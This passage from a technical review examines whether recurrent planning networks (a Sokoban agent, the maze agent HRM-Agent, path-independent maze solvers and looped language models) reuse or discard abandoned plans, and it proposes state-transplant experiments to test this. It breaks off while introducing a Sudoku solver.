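Their intervention added the vector for "never" to every square of the short route at every step. At the start of the long route, they also added the vector for the direction that leads along it, at each step until the agent had made that move. An attempt succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

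| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors beat the random ones in every layer, although the random vectors' results varied widely (standard deviations of up to 38 points). Decoded plans after four steps also showed the long route, so the edits changed more than the next move.

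The experimenters blocked the short route throughout, so the success rates do not measure how long the agent would remember a plan on its own. When they left out the "never" vectors, success fell, but much less for box routes than for the agent's own path. A direction written at the start of a box's route evidently produced much of the success by itself, as one would expect if the network extends whatever fragment is there.

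The agent solved none of a further 200 levels, each with a corridor it must not block, without thinking steps, but it solved most of them when given enough steps. Bush and colleagues then wrote into the state either the agent's move into the corridor or the push that clears its entrance. Even without thinking steps, these edits let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed. Writing the move worked very well in the second layer, where writing the push did no better than a random vector, but in the third layer writing the push worked better than writing the move.

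The move written into the network's state replaces a result that the network would otherwise reach by extending a path back through the whole corridor. A useful fragment in the state can therefore save several steps of computation. Bush and colleagues supplied this fragment and renewed it at every tick until the agent moved the box, so it is still unclear whether fragments of an abandoned plan last long enough to save computation in the same way.

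### Recovery from an imposed plan

The agent usually recovered once Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) stopped imposing a poor plan on it. In one nearly empty level, they used the box-movement probe to dictate the first four steps. At the fifth step, the agent left their path and took a shorter one.

This could be recomputation, meaning that the imposed plan has no further effect once the editing stops and the network works out a new plan from the board. The behavior on the nearly empty level fits this interpretation, but recovery is easy there because a short route takes little time to build, so a network might arrive at it from many different states. The imposed plan could also have delayed the new one without changing it, and comparing only the routes would not reveal the delay.

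On another reading, the network never lost the better plan. The edits left most squares untouched, and these could have held most of the agent's original route. After the editing stopped, the network might have completed that route from the box's new position. The recovery would then be a revision of the agent's earlier plan.

A broader edit would help decide between these readings. The experimenter could overwrite the agent's original route on every square and in every layer, continue the imposed plan for the same four steps, and then stop. If the agent recovers as quickly as before, the original route was not needed. If it recovers more slowly or ends on another route, the original probably helped. Overwriting unrelated path activity to the same extent in a second group of runs would show how much of the delay comes from the disturbance itself.

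Another toy level suggests that the network does not always plan from the board alone. Two equally good paths lead to the only box. Without intervention, the agent takes three steps to the right, returns to the start and goes left. When Taufeeque and colleagues intervened to impose the right-hand path during the first step only, the agent followed it to the end. If the agent crossed the same squares in both runs, it received the same observations for the first three steps, so the later difference in behaviour must come from the network's state, where the effect of the intervention lasted for several steps.

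The edits' effects lasted when the two paths were equally good but usually disappeared when the imposed plan was worse. Stored content may therefore matter mainly when the board doesn't favor one path. This isn't a strict rule, because a nearly finished long route could beat a short one in the two-route experiment. A test on abandoned plans should include levels where two routes tie as well as levels where one is clearly better, since the second kind could hide an influence that appears in the first.

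### The comparison between different abandoned plans

DRC clearly edits paths as it searches, and the written-state test shows that its stored partial plans can determine which route it chooses. But no experiment by Bush and colleagues or Taufeeque and colleagues shows that a route the network has given up affects the route it adopts afterwards.

The missing experiment would transplant the network's recurrent state between runs that abandoned different plans. The level would have two dead ends, A and B, and beyond them two equally good routes to the target. In one run, a temporary wall would block B, so the network would try A and give it up. In the other, a temporary wall would block A, so the network would try B instead. The experimenter would then remove the temporary walls, ensure that the agent and boxes were in identical positions, and continue from each state on the same board. Because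 each state might still encode the removed wall, further runs would pair each temporary wall with the other abandoned path.

Given what is known about the kernels, a network that has just given up A should lose less time there than one that has only tried B. If the two runs differ only in this way, the old plan shortens the computation. If they also take different routes to the target, and each route keeps moves that the network had planned before its first attempt failed, the network has revised its plan. The network could also avoid squares near the abandoned branch even where they are now useful, in which case the new plan would depend on the old one without resembling it.

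Path channels make the experiment easier than it would be in most networks, because an experimenter can read and write a route square by square. But the experimenter would have to exchange the cell state as well as the hidden state, since the cell state may hold a second copy of the path.

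## A maze agent that replans when doors open and close

Unlike the Sokoban agent, HRM-Agent faces changes it didn't cause. Dang and Rawlinson, who introduced it in October 2025, placed it in mazes whose doors open and shut at random, so its route can become impassable at any step. They trained one version that carries its recurrent state from each environment step to the next and another that resets it at every step. Both almost always reach the goal. The evidence for reuse is that the carried state starts each step closer to the values it will end with.

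### A fast state and a slow state

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced the network on which HRM-Agent is based. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, has a fast state z_L and a slow state z_H. In each cycle it updates the fast state T times while the slow state stays fixed, then updates the slow state once:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

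Both f_L and f_H are small Transformers, so each layer can pass information between any two squares of a maze. After N cycles, an output layer computes the answer from z_H, which completes one pass. HRM can make further passes over the same puzzle, each starting from the final states of the previous one.

The two speeds are meant to keep HRM computing usefully for longer. An ordinary recurrent network tends to settle early, after which more updates change little. In HRM, each slow update gives the fast state new conditions to settle under. HRM learned to find shortest paths in 30-by-30 grids from only 1,000 training mazes. When Wang and colleagues decoded its answer partway through, it appeared to explore several paths at once, then drop the blocked ones and refine the rest.

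The repetition may matter more than the two speeds. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* attributes much of HRM's success on abstract puzzles to the repeated outer passes. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) found that recurrent Transformers with a single state did about as well as HRM on Sudoku.

HRM discards both states whenever its input changes, so it never has to handle an outdated route. HRM-Agent can keep both states when the input changes.

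### Learning from rewards in two mazes

HRM learned from complete, correct solutions. HRM-Agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for walking into an obstacle, and nobody shows it a route. Its output layer estimates a value Q for each of the four possible moves, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect after making that move. Training pushes the estimate for the chosen move towards

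y = r + 0.95 · max Q⁻(a′)

Here r is the reward just received, and Q⁻(a′) is the value that a slowly updated copy of the network assigns to the move a′ at the next step. The second term is zero when the episode ends. Because each step of delay multiplies the goal's value by 0.95, a ten-step detour lowers it by about 40%. The network has 541,186 parameters, compared with about 27 million in HRM.

The first environment has four rooms in a ring, with a door between each pair of neighbours. Exactly one door is shut at any time, and at each step the environment redraws at random which door is shut with probability 0.05. The second environment generates a new maze for every episode by adding ten walls at random to a fixed grid, along with five doors. Each door opens or shuts with probability 0.05 per step, so at least one changes on about 23% of steps (1 − 0.95⁵). Sometimes no route is open, and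 the agent has to wait. The agent always sees the whole maze, including the doors.

In the "carry Z" variant, both states start from a random vector at the beginning of an episode and afterwards from their final values at the previous environment step. In "reset Z", they start from a random vector at every step. (A figure caption describes it as a constant random vector, which suggests that the agent gets the same one each time.)

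Training does not send error signals back from one environment step to the previous one, so it can teach the carrying agent to use the state it inherits but never directly rewards the agent for leaving a useful state behind. Dang and Rawlinson also switched off HRM's early stopping, so the network runs for the same number of iterations even after it has settled. In these experiments, a carried state could therefore make the network settle sooner but could not reduce the computation it performed.

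### Both variants reach the goal

Dang and Rawlinson trained each variant five times. After enough training, the agents reached the goal in about 99% of episodes in both environments, and the average episode took close to the theoretical optimum of about ten steps. In the random mazes, the carrying variant learned faster in four of the five runs. If both variants were equally likely to learn faster, the carrying variant would still win at least four of five runs about 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an advantage. It is also evidence about how fast the agents learn, not how they replan once trained.

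They argue that an agent must be able to pass through three doorways in a row to succeed in more than 87.5% of four-room episodes. The figure makes sense if start and goal are equally likely to be in any room. Half of all pairs are then in neighbouring rooms, and the door between them is shut a quarter of the time, so the direct route is blocked in one episode in eight. But an agent could also wait for that door to reopen, which takes 20 to 27 steps on average, depending on whether the random draw can pick the same door again. Since an episode can last 80 steps, an agent that always waited would also succeed about 99% of the time. The short average episodes are better evidence than the success rate that the agent takes detours.

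### Recomputing the route before every move

The reset agent finds near-optimal routes even though the only trace of its earlier plan that carries over to the next environment step is its position. This shows that reuse isn't necessary in mazes of this size, because the network can compute what it needs from scratch before each move.

The agent's design makes this plausible. The observation has 121 entries, which fits a grid of 11 by 11 squares. One pass consists of two cycles, each with two fast updates and one slow one, and every update goes through four layers. A single pass therefore runs 24 layers in sequence, and information can cross the whole grid in any one of them. The Sokoban network, by contrast, runs nine layers per environment step, and its paths grow one square per layer.

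The larger HRM also builds routes quickly. Rodrigues and Kang found that on 30-by-30 mazes, the share of its decoded answers that were valid paths rose from 24.7% at the first step to 88.7% at the second, then levelled off near 93%. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that on mazes, HRM's states changed most sharply at the first step, when the decoded answer already contained much of the solution.

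Recomputation is less successful in Sokoban. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) compares Sokoban agents trained with and without a state carried between environment steps, using roughly equal computation per step. The agents without a carried state did worse at all three compute budgets and needed more layers. At the smallest budget, their best design had eight layers, compared with four for the agents with a carried state. Both kinds of agent went through their layers only once per environment step, whereas HRM-Agent repeats its updates. The reset variant's success therefore applies to small mazes and a network with many layers of computation per move.

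It also doesn't show how the carrying agent works. That agent could recompute every route too, since the task allows it, or it could depend on its stored state as the Sokoban network does.

### What the convergence curves measure

To look for reuse, Dang and Rawlinson measured how far the state is from its final value after each iteration:

D(i) = average over all components of (zⁱ − z^final)²

They calculated D separately for the fast and slow states and took the median over many steps from test episodes. The first value, D(1), describes the state after one update rather than the starting vector. They compared four conditions, which differed in whether the state was carried over or reset and whether any door had changed since the previous environment step.

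| Comparison | Four rooms | Random mazes |
|---|---|---|
| First distance, carried versus reset | smaller when carried | smaller when carried |
| First distance in the carrying agent, after a door change versus no change | larger after a change | larger after a change |
| Settling | the slow state's curve peaks at the fourth recurrent step | faster when carried, whether or not a door changed |

These results match what they predicted for a state that contains a route. Such a state needs little correction when the doors haven't changed, because most of the old route remains usable, and more when they have.

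The peak in the four-room curve shows that D doesn't always measure progress. The slow state moves away from its final value before approaching it, so a small distance at one iteration doesn't necessarily mean the computation is nearly finished.

A lower curve also doesn't necessarily fall faster. With the averaging rule s(t+1) = (s(t) + 1)/2, each iteration divides the squared distance by four. A run that starts with a quarter of another run's squared distance therefore stays one iteration ahead, but both converge at the same rate. To measure the work saved from these curves, an experimenter would have to choose a tolerance and count the iterations each run needs to reach it.

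Dang and Rawlinson also plotted how far the state moves from its value after the first update. It moves less in the carrying agent, and carrying makes a bigger difference than a door change does. They suggest that the agent's paths are therefore more consistent from one step to the next. But the final point on this plot is the squared distance between z¹ and z^final, which is also the first point on the convergence curve, so the plot adds little independent evidence. It also does not compare the paths themselves.

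### What a closer starting state can mean

Dang and Rawlinson conclude that the carrying agent shows signs of reusing earlier computation. Some reuse is likely, but the agent may be reusing its representation of the maze rather than its plan. Walls stay put throughout an episode and most doors stay as they were, so a carried state could already represent them correctly, whereas an agent whose state is reset has to encode them again.

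Suppose, for illustration, that filling in the walls and doors accounts for 0.9 of the squared distance from a fresh start, and working out the route accounts for the other 0.1. If a network kept the map but recomputed the whole route, its curve would start at 0.1 instead of 1, even though it had kept none of its old plan.

Dang and Rawlinson hypothesise that HRM-Agent's state holds part or all of the path, because the best next move depends on a viable way to a distant goal. But a network that stored only distances to the goal, as D* Lite does, could produce the same pattern of curves. Nobody decoded a plan from HRM-Agent or patched its state to see whether the agent's moves changed accordingly.

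The carried and reset curves also come from separately trained networks, which may devote different shares of their states to walls, doors and routes, so the same difference in D could mean different things in each. Comparing steps with and without a door change in the carrying agent avoids this problem, since both curves come from the same networks. But a door change alters the input at that door's square, so the state there may have to change even if the route does not.

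Most door changes probably leave the agent's route intact. If the route through a random maze uses one open door, that door shuts with probability 0.05 at each step, while the probability that at least one door changes is 0.226. Only about 22% of the steps in the "changed" condition would then block the route. Dang and Rawlinson acknowledge that irrelevant changes dilute the effect, so a blocked route might disturb the state more than their curves show. Mixing relevant and irrelevant changes also weakens their case for reuse after a change. The carried state may begin closer to its final value in this condition mainly because the old route usually still works, and the median could hide what happens when the agent has to abandon that route.

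D also compares each run only with its own final state, so it can't show whether a carried state and a fresh one would lead to the same route on the same maze. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) reports that HRM has several fixed points, which are states that further updates leave unchanged. If HRM-Agent does too, a carried state could quickly lead to a different result than a fresh one would.

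### Resetting the agent when a door blocks its route

The missing check would use an agent trained to carry its state. The experimenter would first let a copy of the agent walk on with all the doors frozen, to see which route the agent is about to take. When a door on that route shuts, one copy would continue from the saved fast and slow states and another from a fresh vector, with the doors fixed from then on.

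HRM-Agent suits this test unusually well because its episodes begin at random locations with random goals. Most mid-episode positions could also have been starting positions, so a fresh start there is much less artificial.

Applying the output layer after every iteration would show when the preferred move stops changing. This measures replanning more directly than the distance to the final state does, although training optimised only the output after the last iteration. In a second set of runs, the experimenter could shut a door away from the route. Both kinds of closure require an update to the map, so extra time after a closure on the route would suggest how long the network takes to replace its plan.

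The four-room maze is poorly suited to the transplant test, which would show whether parts of the old plan survive. With one door of the ring shut, only one sequence of rooms leads directly from the agent to the goal, so the old plan could affect which squares the agent crosses inside a room but not which rooms it goes through.

A random maze can have two equally short routes to the goal beyond the blocked stretch. The experimenter could give two runs different plans for that part of the maze, then shut the same door before the fork in both. The experimenter could also vary the door histories separately to rule out an outdated map.

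Dang and Rawlinson worry that carrying the state could limit its variety on harder problems, and suggest carrying it only with some probability p at each step. This would help because training would then include both carried and fresh states in the middle of an episode.

### Later tests on related networks

Two papers from 2026 cover parts of this check in other settings. *Think Before You Paint* (2026) adds a recursive reasoning network to a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in stages. It varies how often the reasoning state is reset between stages and concludes that the state is worth preserving. However, the puzzle stays the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't test whether a state remains useful after a change makes its solution wrong. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) uses rewards to train a fast–slow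 network on mazes with doors and keys. Its agent sees only the nearest 7 by 7 squares and may need memory simply to know what lies elsewhere, so its success doesn't show how much keeping an old plan helps.

Rodrigues and Kang come closer by transplanting states in the original HRM. They replaced one of its states at a single step with the corresponding state from another maze, then let the network continue on the original maze. Without intervention, the network found a valid path in 92% of cases. Transplanting the fast state at step 4 or later lowered that rate by 43 to 56 percentage points. Transplanting the slow state made little difference until the final step, when it lowered the rate by 26 points. They conclude that the fast state carries the intermediate path, so a transplant in HRM-Agent should include it.

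Setting the fast state to zero at a single step never lowered the score by more than 4.5 points. The network evidently recovered much better from missing content than from another maze's content, even when most of its 16 passes remained. An abandoned plan might likewise do more harm than a blank state. But the transplanted state presumably represented the other maze's walls as well as its route, and HRM's training never required it to continue from a state from a different input. The version of HRM-Agent that carries its state forward had to do this in training each time a door changed, so it may have learned to correct an outdated state.

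Their linear probe predicted from the slow state, with 95.7% accuracy, whether the decoded path was valid, but removing the directions that such probes used had no more effect than removing random ones. In HRM-Agent, the route the agent actually walks would therefore be a safer measure of the plan than a probe alone.

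## Maze solvers trained to reach one answer from any starting state

Some researchers have trained maze solvers with roughly the aim of reaching the same route from a carried state as from a fresh one. Dang and Rawlinson's training did not require this of HRM-Agent. The maze solvers don't control an agent; they receive a picture of a whole, unchanging maze and repeat the same update until they can mark the squares on the route. If the result is the same from every starting state, an abandoned plan can delay the final route but can't change it.

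### Supplying the maze again at every iteration

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, trained networks on mazes of 9 by 9 squares and tested them on much larger ones. In an older design, the network turned the maze x into a starting state and then computed each new state from the previous one alone, so s(t+1) = F(s(t)). If the state lost information about a wall, the network could not recover it. Bansal and colleagues added what they call recall, which supplies the maze again at every iteration, so s(t+1) = F(s(t), x).

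They also trained the network from partly run states. For each batch of mazes they draw a random number n, run the network for n iterations without learning from them, and treat the result as a new starting state. The network must then produce the solution after k further iterations, where k is also random and n + k is at most 30. Since the network can't tell how many iterations came before, it can't learn a step that happens only at iteration five, for example. It has to improve whatever partial solution it receives. The full training loss combines this with the ordinary loss after 30 iterations from the usual start:

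L = (1 − α) · L_30 + α · L_progressive

For mazes, the best networks used an α of only 0.01.

On 59-by-59 mazes, networks with both changes averaged 97.3% accuracy. Networks with recall alone reached 82.7%, and networks without recall solved none. With 2,000 iterations, the best design solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201 by 201 squares, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. Recall also prevented what Bansal and colleagues call overthinking, in which a network reaches the correct answer but stops producing it if it keeps running.

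### Corrupting the state and exchanging it between mazes

Bansal and colleagues also altered the state while networks solved 13-by-13 mazes. They added random noise after the first iteration, set the whole state to zero, or swapped in the state the network had reached after 50 iterations on a different maze. The table gives the average number of iterations to a solution, with the best accuracy in brackets.

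| Training | No interference | Noise | Zeros | Another maze's state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and partly run states | 22.10 (100%) | 25.10 (100%) | 22.48 (100%) | 28.79 (100%) |
| Recall only | 23.54 (100%) | 35.70 (100%) | 35.04 (96%) | 33.92 (97%) |

Networks without recall solved no mazes after any of these changes. For zeros and swaps this was inevitable, because the state was their only record of the maze.

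Networks with both changes needed about six more iterations from another maze's finished state than from zeros, presumably because they had to clear the irrelevant route. (The main text places the zeroing after iteration 50 and the appendix at the first iteration, but the count from zeros is close to that of an undisturbed run.) With zeros as the blank state, the work saved is 1 − 28.79/22.48, or about −28%. Training had not directly prepared the networks for this, since the partly run states always came from the maze being solved. In Rodrigues and Kang's experiment, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model often failed after a similar transplant, but it had at most 12 passes left to recover.

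An abandoned plan usually belongs to the same maze, so it should hinder the network less than a plan from another maze. In the closest test, Bansal and colleagues let the network solve a maze for 50 iterations and then moved the end two steps closer to the start. Networks with recall solved the new problem in very few iterations. But the new route was the old one without its last two squares, so the network never had to give up a branch.

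These mazes have no loops, so exactly one route joins any two squares. Closing a passage on that route would leave no route, so an experimenter would have to open another passage at the same time to force the network onto a different branch. Comparing the network's run after this change with one started from zeros would measure the work saved when the plan has to change. It couldn't measure inherited content, because the new maze would also have only one correct route.

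The simpler prefix-sum task gives clearer evidence that starting from an old state can reduce computation time. The network receives a string of bits and must report, for each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd. Flipping one bit reverses the answer at that position and every later one, but leaves the earlier answers correct. Bansal and colleagues flipped a bit after the network had solved a 48-bit string, and found that recovery time fell roughly linearly as the flipped bit's position got closer to the end. A network that started over would need about the same time wherever the flipped bit was, so this network evidently kept the part of its answer that was still valid.

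### Path independence and how to score it

Anil and colleagues call a network path independent on a given input if its computation approaches the same limiting behaviour from every starting state. This behaviour can be a single fixed point or a cycle that the state repeats forever.

A network needs recall to solve mazes from any starting state. Without it, a path-independent network would lose the maze along with its starting state, and would give the same answer to every maze.

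To measure the property, Anil and colleagues run the network from zeros on two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and save the end states z₁′ and z₂′. They then exchange these, running x₁ from z₂′ and x₂ from z₁′, which gives new end states z₁″ and z₂″. The asymptotic alignment score is

score = ½ [ cos(z₁″, z₁′) + cos(z₂″, z₂′) ]

where cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). A score of 1 means that both runs on the same input end in states that point in the same direction. In practice they average over larger batches.

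The score compares whole states, so a low value doesn't prove that the decoded routes differ. A high value could also be luck, because the exchange covers only a few of the possible starting states. Anil and colleagues therefore used an optimiser to search for starting states that led to a different final state. On 13-by-13 mazes, one network kept its score of 1.00 and its 100% accuracy under this attack. Another scored 0.32 but still solved 87% of the mazes from the usual start. From the starting states that the search found, its score fell to 0.09 and it solved none.

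Across networks that differed in depth, solver and training method, Anil and colleagues found a strong correlation between the score and accuracy on a mixture of training-sized and larger problems. This held when the networks ran for enough iterations. Such a correlation could have another cause, so they also retrained 12 prefix-sum networks in ways meant to change the property itself:

- Starting half of each batch from random noise and the other half from zeros raised both path independence and accuracy. They kept the zeros because the networks start from zeros when tested.
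- Varying the number of iterations at random during training also raised both.
- Penalising the network when different starts led to similar end states lowered both.

These results support a causal link for prefix sums. For mazes, the comparison between networks remains a correlation.

Some shallow networks trained from mixed starts were still far from aligned after the number of iterations used in training, and became path independent only when they ran for longer.

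### How an old plan's influence fades

After a path-independent network settles, its new plan doesn't depend on the one it abandoned, so the plan holds no record that a branch failed. Starting from the old state can still reduce the computation needed, much as D* Lite reuses stored distances and finds a route as short as a fresh search would.

A one-number example shows how the influence disappears. Suppose that

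z(k+1) = a · z(k) + b(x)

where a lies between 0 and 1. The value settles at z* = b(x)/(1 − a), and after k iterations

z(k) − z* = aᵏ · (z(0) − z*)

Two runs on the same input therefore differ by aᵏ times their original difference.

In the example maze, z is the network's preference between the two western passages, negative for the upper one and positive for the lower one. With a = 0.8, b is −0.2 while the upper passage is better, and z settles at −1. When the upper door shuts, b becomes 0.2 and z settles at 1 instead. The table compares starting from the carried state, from a blank state, and from the state of a run that already favoured the lower passage.

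| Iterations after the change | From −1 (carried) | From 0 (blank) | From 0.9 | Carried and blank differ by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 3 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

If it had to act after three iterations, a network that had carried its state would still head for the shut door, but one that had started from a blank state would not. Both runs end at 1. The blank run takes 21 iterations to come within 0.01 of that value. The carried run, whose starting state favoured the upper passage, takes 24, about 14% more. The run from 0.9, which favoured the lower passage, takes 11, about 48% fewer than the blank run.

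The rate of fading also affects when an experimenter can call a plan settled. In this example, each iteration moves z by (1 − a) times the remaining distance, so the distance left is the next step divided by (1 − a). At a = 0.8 that is five times the step, and at a = 0.99 it is a hundred times. Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, give a similar bound for networks:

‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖F(z, x) − z‖ / (1 − L)

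Here L is the largest factor by which the update multiplies distances near the fixed point z*, and it must be below 1. A state that barely changes between updates can still be some distance from z* and retain traces of the old plan.

If every pair of states moves closer together in this way, the network must have a single fixed point. Anil and colleagues did not build this guarantee into their networks, so the networks could have learned several fixed points for the same maze. Any path independence the networks have comes from training and may not extend to other kinds of maze.

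### Changing the mazes in other ways

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested one of the best networks from each project. DT-Net, from Bansal and colleagues, uses recall and was trained from partly run states. PI-Net, from Anil and colleagues, was trained with random starts and varied iteration counts. Both networks were trained only on 9-by-9 mazes with no loops, in which the start was always a dead end.

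With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all 100 mazes at each tested size up to 99 by 99 squares. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but got worse beyond 59 by 59, and running it for 3,000 iterations instead of 1,000 made no difference.

Seemingly minor changes to the mazes reduced accuracy more than increasing their size did. When the start could have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. The networks failed more often as the number of open neighbours increased. Adding loops to the mazes also sharply reduced both networks' accuracy. Extra iterations did not fix either problem.

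DT-Net's failures on mazes with loops suggest that it has learned something like dead-end filling. In this method, a program fills in every square that has only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the end, and repeats this until nothing changes. In a maze without loops, only the route remains. A loop has no dead end, so the program never fills it. Knutson and colleagues compared DT-Net with this method on 143,000 mazes, and the outputs matched 98.8% of the time, including cases where both were wrong. DT-Net doesn't follow the method exactly, since it failed on some mazes where the start had several neighbours and dead-end filling would have worked. PI-Net's outputs often looked similar to those of dead-end filling but lacked some segments.

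Ordinary dead-end filling is also not path independent. It never reopens a square, so if it started from another maze's finished state, it would leave parts of the correct route filled in. The best networks in the swap experiment recovered from such states in every maze. If DT-Net works by filling dead ends, it must also be able to reopen squares that are free in the current maze. A planning network would need the same ability to return to a branch after a door reopened.

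### Cycles, fixed points and the claim of one answer

Knutson and colleagues also examined where the states end up by applying topological data analysis to the states from iterations 3,001 to 3,400. This method counts the separate clusters a set of points forms and the holes it encloses. One cluster without a hole indicates a fixed point, while two clusters indicate a state that jumps back and forth between them.

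PI-Net settled on a fixed point in every maze. DT-Net did so in only 15 of 100 mazes at 9 by 9 squares and in none at the larger sizes. It usually alternated between two points, doing so in 79 of the smallest mazes and in at least 95 of 100 at each size from 29 by 29 up. In a few mazes it alternated between two loops. These differences had no visible relation to accuracy. DT-Net solved the largest mazes while its state kept cycling, and PI-Net settled on wrong answers in some of them.

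Neither result shows whether the networks are path independent, because Knutson and colleagues did not compare starting states. DT-Net could still be path independent if it reaches the same cycle from every start, since the definition by Anil and colleagues allows cycles. PI-Net reached a fixed point from one start, but it might reach a different one from another start.

If two runs reach the same two-point cycle but stop at opposite points, their alignment score could be low even though both states decode to the same route. Comparing decoded routes over several late iterations avoids this.

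A greater difficulty is that the training mazes had only one correct route. Any network that solves them from every starting state must give the same answer each time, so this consistency does not show how it would handle two equally good routes. When Knutson and colleagues added loops to the mazes, DT-Net often kept both ways round a loop in its output. In those cases it had not chosen a route, so an experimenter could not test whether it would keep its choice.

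New networks were much better at mazes with loops, even when Knutson and colleagues added loops to the training mazes by removing each wall with a probability of only 1%. These networks were also worse at mazes larger than those in training, and the researchers could no longer match their behaviour to a known method. Such networks would be better subjects for the missing test, in which the experimenter gives a network the same looped maze with two different old plans.

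### Several possible end states for one maze

Huang and colleagues drop the requirement that each input has a single end state. They describe a network's long-run behaviour in terms of attractors, which are states, or small sets of states, that the network moves towards from nearby states. One maze may have a correct attractor and several wrong ones, and the starting state determines which one the network reaches.

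A small change to the numerical example shows what this means for an old plan. Let

z(k+1) = tanh(2 · z(k) + c)

where negative values of z again stand for the upper passage and positive values for the lower one, and c is the strength with which the maze favours the lower. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. If both passages are equally good, c is 0, and z settles at −0.96 or 0.96, depending on the sign of its starting value.

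Suppose the network has settled on the upper passage. If the lower one becomes slightly better, so that c is 0.3, the carried state stays negative, at −0.91, while a run started from zero ends at 0.98. The network keeps its old choice even though it would choose the lower passage from scratch. If the upper door shuts and c rises to 0.6, the negative end state disappears. The carried state becomes positive at the twelfth iteration, and both runs end at the same value.

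If each half of the two-part maze had its own copy of this rule, shutting the upper western door would change the western choice but not the eastern one. An upper–lower plan would become lower–lower, and upper–upper would become lower–upper. The network would discard its old choice where the input forces a change and keep it where two options tie. Testing path independence on the western half alone would not show that the eastern choice still depends on the old plan.

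Huang and colleagues try to make the correct attractor easier to reach by starting each training run from random values and adding a little noise at every iteration. Their main maze test used 30-by-30 mazes, each with a unique shortest route. They tested a small version of the Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler relative of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, because larger networks solved almost every maze, which made it hard to compare methods.

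| Training and testing | Mazes solved |
|---|---|
| Fixed start, 16 passes | 44.9% |
| Random starts in training, 16 passes | 68.6% |
| Random starts and noise in training, 16 passes | 82.2% |
| The same network, 64 passes | 88.9% |
| The same network, 64 passes from each of 128 starts | 93.0% |

In the last row, Huang and colleagues kept the answer of the run whose state changed least at the end. They warn that this rule is unreliable without the new training, because the original network can settle firmly on a wrong answer.

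Path independence is measured here as the average gap, over all mazes, between a network's accuracy across 128 random starting states and its accuracy in a single run. The gap fell from 28.6 percentage points in the original network to 3.7 in the one trained with random starting states, and to 1.3 when training also included noise. Unlike the alignment score, this measure doesn't compare states or routes, so a maze that the network gets wrong from every start has a gap of zero even if the wrong routes are all different.

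A rough calculation suggests that most of the remaining errors are of this kind. If the network solves a maze with probability p from a random start, the expected gap for that maze is about 2p(1 − p). An average gap of 1.3 points means that in about 0.7% of cases, a run fails and an independent second run succeeds. Since 17.8% of runs fail at 16 passes, a new start would succeed in only about 4% of those cases, and the network has become more consistent in both its failures and its successes.

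Huang and colleagues report that random starts and noise were counterproductive on an older set of mazes, where extra iterations left accuracy flat or slightly lower. Most of those mazes have several shortest routes, but the training data mark only one as correct. They attribute the results to the loss, which penalises the network for finding any of the other valid routes and so produces several weak, competing attractors. They built the new mazes to remove this ambiguity.

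The best evidence that these solvers reach a single answer therefore comes from mazes with only one shortest route. An old plan could most easily survive in mazes with several equally good routes, and this kind of training broke down there. A loss that accepted every shortest route would remove the unfair penalty, but it would also give the network no reason to pick the same route from every starting state. The network could then find a correct route every time while its old plan still determined which one.

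### Random starts in language models with repeated layers

Some language models also apply the same block of layers several times before predicting the next token. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) reports that path independence emerged in a large model of this type, and that the number of iterations the model needed to settle varied with the context.

Later experiments found that random starting states are not necessary for good predictions. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), a small model that started from random values had a prediction error 0.011 nats higher than one that started from its encoded input. Its perplexity, the effective number of equally likely next tokens, was therefore about 1.1% higher. Repeating the input mattered much more, since a version that received it only at the start failed to train.

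*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) found that starting from the encoded input worked better than starting from a random state on six of ten benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that it did not test the same model from several starting states or for more iterations than in training. The comparison shows which start gives the better model, but a model can do well from its usual start and still depend on it, as the maze network that fell from 87% accuracy to zero did.

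## Sudoku solvers that find the answer long after their normal stopping point

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a small network that solves Sudoku puzzles and normally stops after 16 steps. On hard puzzles its answer at that point is often wrong, but if the network keeps running, it may find the solution dozens of steps later. By then it has produced and discarded a series of wrong grids. The solution may build on those grids or come from an attempt independent of them.

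A Sudoku grid has nine rows, nine columns and nine three-by-three boxes, and each must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. The puzzle supplies some digits and the solver fills in the rest. Each puzzle in these experiments has only one solution.

### A candidate grid in place of a plan

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced TRM as a simpler version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with a single two-layer network and at most 7 million parameters. TRM carries a working state z and an answer state y. Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026), in *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, give its updates for a puzzle x as

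z ← f(x + y + z), repeated n times

y ← f(y + z)

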